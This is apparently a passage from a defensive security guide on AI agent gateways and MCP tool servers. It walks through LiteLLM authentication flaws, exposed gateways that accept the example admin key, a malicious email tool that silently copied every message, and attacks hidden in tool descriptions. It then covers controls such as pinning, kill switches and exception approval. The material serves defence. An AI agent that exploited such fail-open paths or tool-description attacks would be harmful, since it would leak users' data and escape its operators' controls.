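| Added | Cause | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| May | The gateway handled keys unsafely when it looked them up in its database | Read and possibly change the database, which holds credentials |
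| June | A feature for testing new tool servers accepted commands from any logged-in user | Run commands on the gateway's machine |
| September | When a key was invalid, the gateway created an empty login instead of refusing the request | List and call the tools behind the gateway |

Paganini (2026) reports in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM to its Known Exploited* that attackers were using the first flaw within days of its publication. The Hacker News (2026) lists the versions affected by the June flaw, which version 1.83.7 fixed. Version 1.84.0 fixed the September flaw. Inclusion in CISA's list confirms that somebody exploited a flaw, but not how many organisations they attacked.

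The September flaw was the first in an MCP component to reach the list, according to Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026). It was a fail-open path that an operator could easily overlook. Fernhill might set its decision point to fail closed and assume that covered everything, while the login check in front of it let unauthenticated callers through. The $500 limit might still hold, but Fernhill couldn't reliably enforce a rule that only the service agent may issue refunds, because it couldn't be sure which agent was calling.

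Operators also leave gateways open by mistake. Wiz, a cloud security company, tested 3,074 LiteLLM gateways that were reachable from the internet and found that 294 accepted an example administrator key, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026). The sample excluded gateways on private networks, so the rate among all users could be quite different. Bifrost, one of the gateways in GatewayBench, had a flaw that let strangers run commands if the operator had left management logins turned off, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026). Its developers have since fixed the flaw.

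Microsoft (2026) investigated attacks on a LiteLLM gateway and two other AI systems. The attackers tried to steal credentials, keep their access and make money from the victims' computing power. Wiz set up decoy servers and recorded attacks on LiteLLM and MCP servers, including credential theft and cryptocurrency mining (eSecurity Planet, *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*, 2026).

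### An email tool that copied every message

A gateway that works as intended can still forward a call to a malicious tool. Postmark, a service for sending email, publishes an official MCP server. In 2025, an unaffiliated developer copied its code and published it as a package called postmark-mcp. The security company Koi found that the first 15 versions worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

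Suppose Fernhill's service agent had used this package to answer a customer:

1. The agent calls the email tool with the customer's address, a subject and a message.
2. The gateway checks that the address belongs to the customer and that the message contains only her own order. Both are true, so it allows the call.
3. The tool server adds the hidden recipient and passes the email to Postmark.
4. The server reports success, and the gateway logs an email to one recipient.

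The policy decision was correct for the call it evaluated, and the log recorded that call accurately. The leak happened afterwards, inside the tool server.

Allowing the server to connect only to Postmark probably wouldn't have helped either, because the hidden copy was sent through Postmark like any other email. Fernhill would have needed to inspect the server's outgoing requests, review each new version of the package before installing it, or compare the recipients in its mail logs with those in the gateway's log. Cloudflare runs its tool servers centrally, which makes reviewing new versions easier because one team chooses the software and decides when to update it.

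Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and that 3,000 to 15,000 emails leaked each day. Both numbers are guesses. Koi assumed that 20% of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each accounted for 10 to 50 emails a day. The leak was fairly new when it became public. The malicious version appeared on 17 September, according to The Hacker News (2025), and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, followed on 26 September. The developer deleted the package from the public repository, but that didn't remove it from machines that already had it.

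### Controls beyond the gateway

InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production*, an engineer's account from July 2026, argues that a gateway is necessary but not sufficient. It identifies the earliest trustworthy place to stop each kind of failure and groups these places into four layers. The gateway contributes to only two of them, and only partially.

| Layer | Example of a failure | Main control | Cost |
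|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | A tool passes an argument to the command line, which runs part of it as a command | Code that treats arguments only as data | Small: developers can automate the check |
| Management | Anyone on the network can open a testing console | A login for every console | Developers have to change how they work |
| Outgoing connections | A tool server sends its own access token to an attacker | Approved destinations and narrow tokens | Somebody must maintain a list for each server |
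| Meaning | A server changes what a tool does after approval | Comparison with the approved description | Legitimate updates need another review |

The argument rests partly on about thirty flaws that researchers reported in MCP deployments in the first sixty days of 2026. Thirteen were in the execution layer and six in the management layer. These counts show where people found flaws, which may not be where attackers do the most harm. But LiteLLM's June flaw was in a management feature, and the engineer's team found a testing tool on its internal network that required no login and took twenty minutes to shut down.

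For the fourth layer, the engineer recommends pinning, in which the gateway stores a hash of each tool's name, description and inputs when somebody approves the tool, and checks it again whenever the server reconnects or updates. The gateway accepts cosmetic changes automatically and holds other changes for human review, because reviewers who have to approve every small edit soon stop reading the edits.

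Pinning would have missed the Postmark copy because the malicious line changed nothing the hash covers. The automatic approval also carries some risk, because attacks hidden in tool descriptions often succeeded in GatewayBench. Fernhill should probably treat any change to their wording as significant.

The engineer recommends a four-week rollout that starts with logins for management tools, followed by safe execution, outgoing connections and pinning. The engineer also recommends alerts for unusual behaviour, which took two to three weeks of traffic to become reliable. Running each tool in its own temporary environment added 50 to 200 milliseconds per call in the team's tests. That delay is acceptable for an agent answering email, but a developer waiting for a coding assistant might notice it.

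### Operating a shared rule

One benefit Microsoft lists is that "policies land once and apply everywhere". Policy mistakes also apply everywhere, though observe mode can reveal many of them before they stop any refunds. Fernhill could then enforce a new rule for one agent before the others, but it would have to run two versions of its policy for a while. The audit log would need to include the version, or nobody could tell later why two agents got different answers.

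If an attacker gains control of the service agent, Fernhill has to stop the agent's refunds within minutes. For such emergencies, Microsoft keeps kill switches in both the client and the gateway and rehearses using them. It can also block destructive actions while allowing reads, which would let Fernhill's agent keep answering questions about deliveries.

#### Staying available while failing closed

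A second gateway makes it easier to fail closed, because work stops only when both gateways are down. If each gateway were down 1% of the time and their failures were independent, both would be down at once 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year instead of 88 hours.

The two gateways often won't fail independently, though, because they run the same software and load the same policy. A faulty rule or a malicious update would reach both. Fernhill could update one gateway first and wait before updating the other, but the LiteLLM incidents show how hard it is to choose the delay. A company that waited one day before installing new versions would have avoided the malicious release in March, but one that waited two weeks to install the fix for the database flaw would have been exposed while attackers were exploiting the flaw.

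#### Who may grant an exception

The published accounts give more detail on how companies approve tool servers than on how they grant exceptions to rules. Suppose Fernhill recalls a $620 stove and 300 customers request refunds. Managers would need days to approve the refunds one by one.

Switching the whole gateway to observe mode would be too broad, and the existing prohibition would override a new Cedar permit for the stove refunds. Somebody has to write an exception into the prohibition, limited to this stove, $620 and the week of the recall. The product's identity should come from the order database rather than the agent's request.

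Finance should decide whether to grant the exception, because it owns the rule. The service team wants the exception and so shouldn't approve it, and the gateway's administrators can install it but don't bear the cost of a bad refund. Anyone who can edit the prohibition can also delete it, so a second person should review the change. Finance also has to answer quickly, because if an exception takes two weeks, the service team may ask for the payment password back and issue the refunds with a script that bypasses the gateway.
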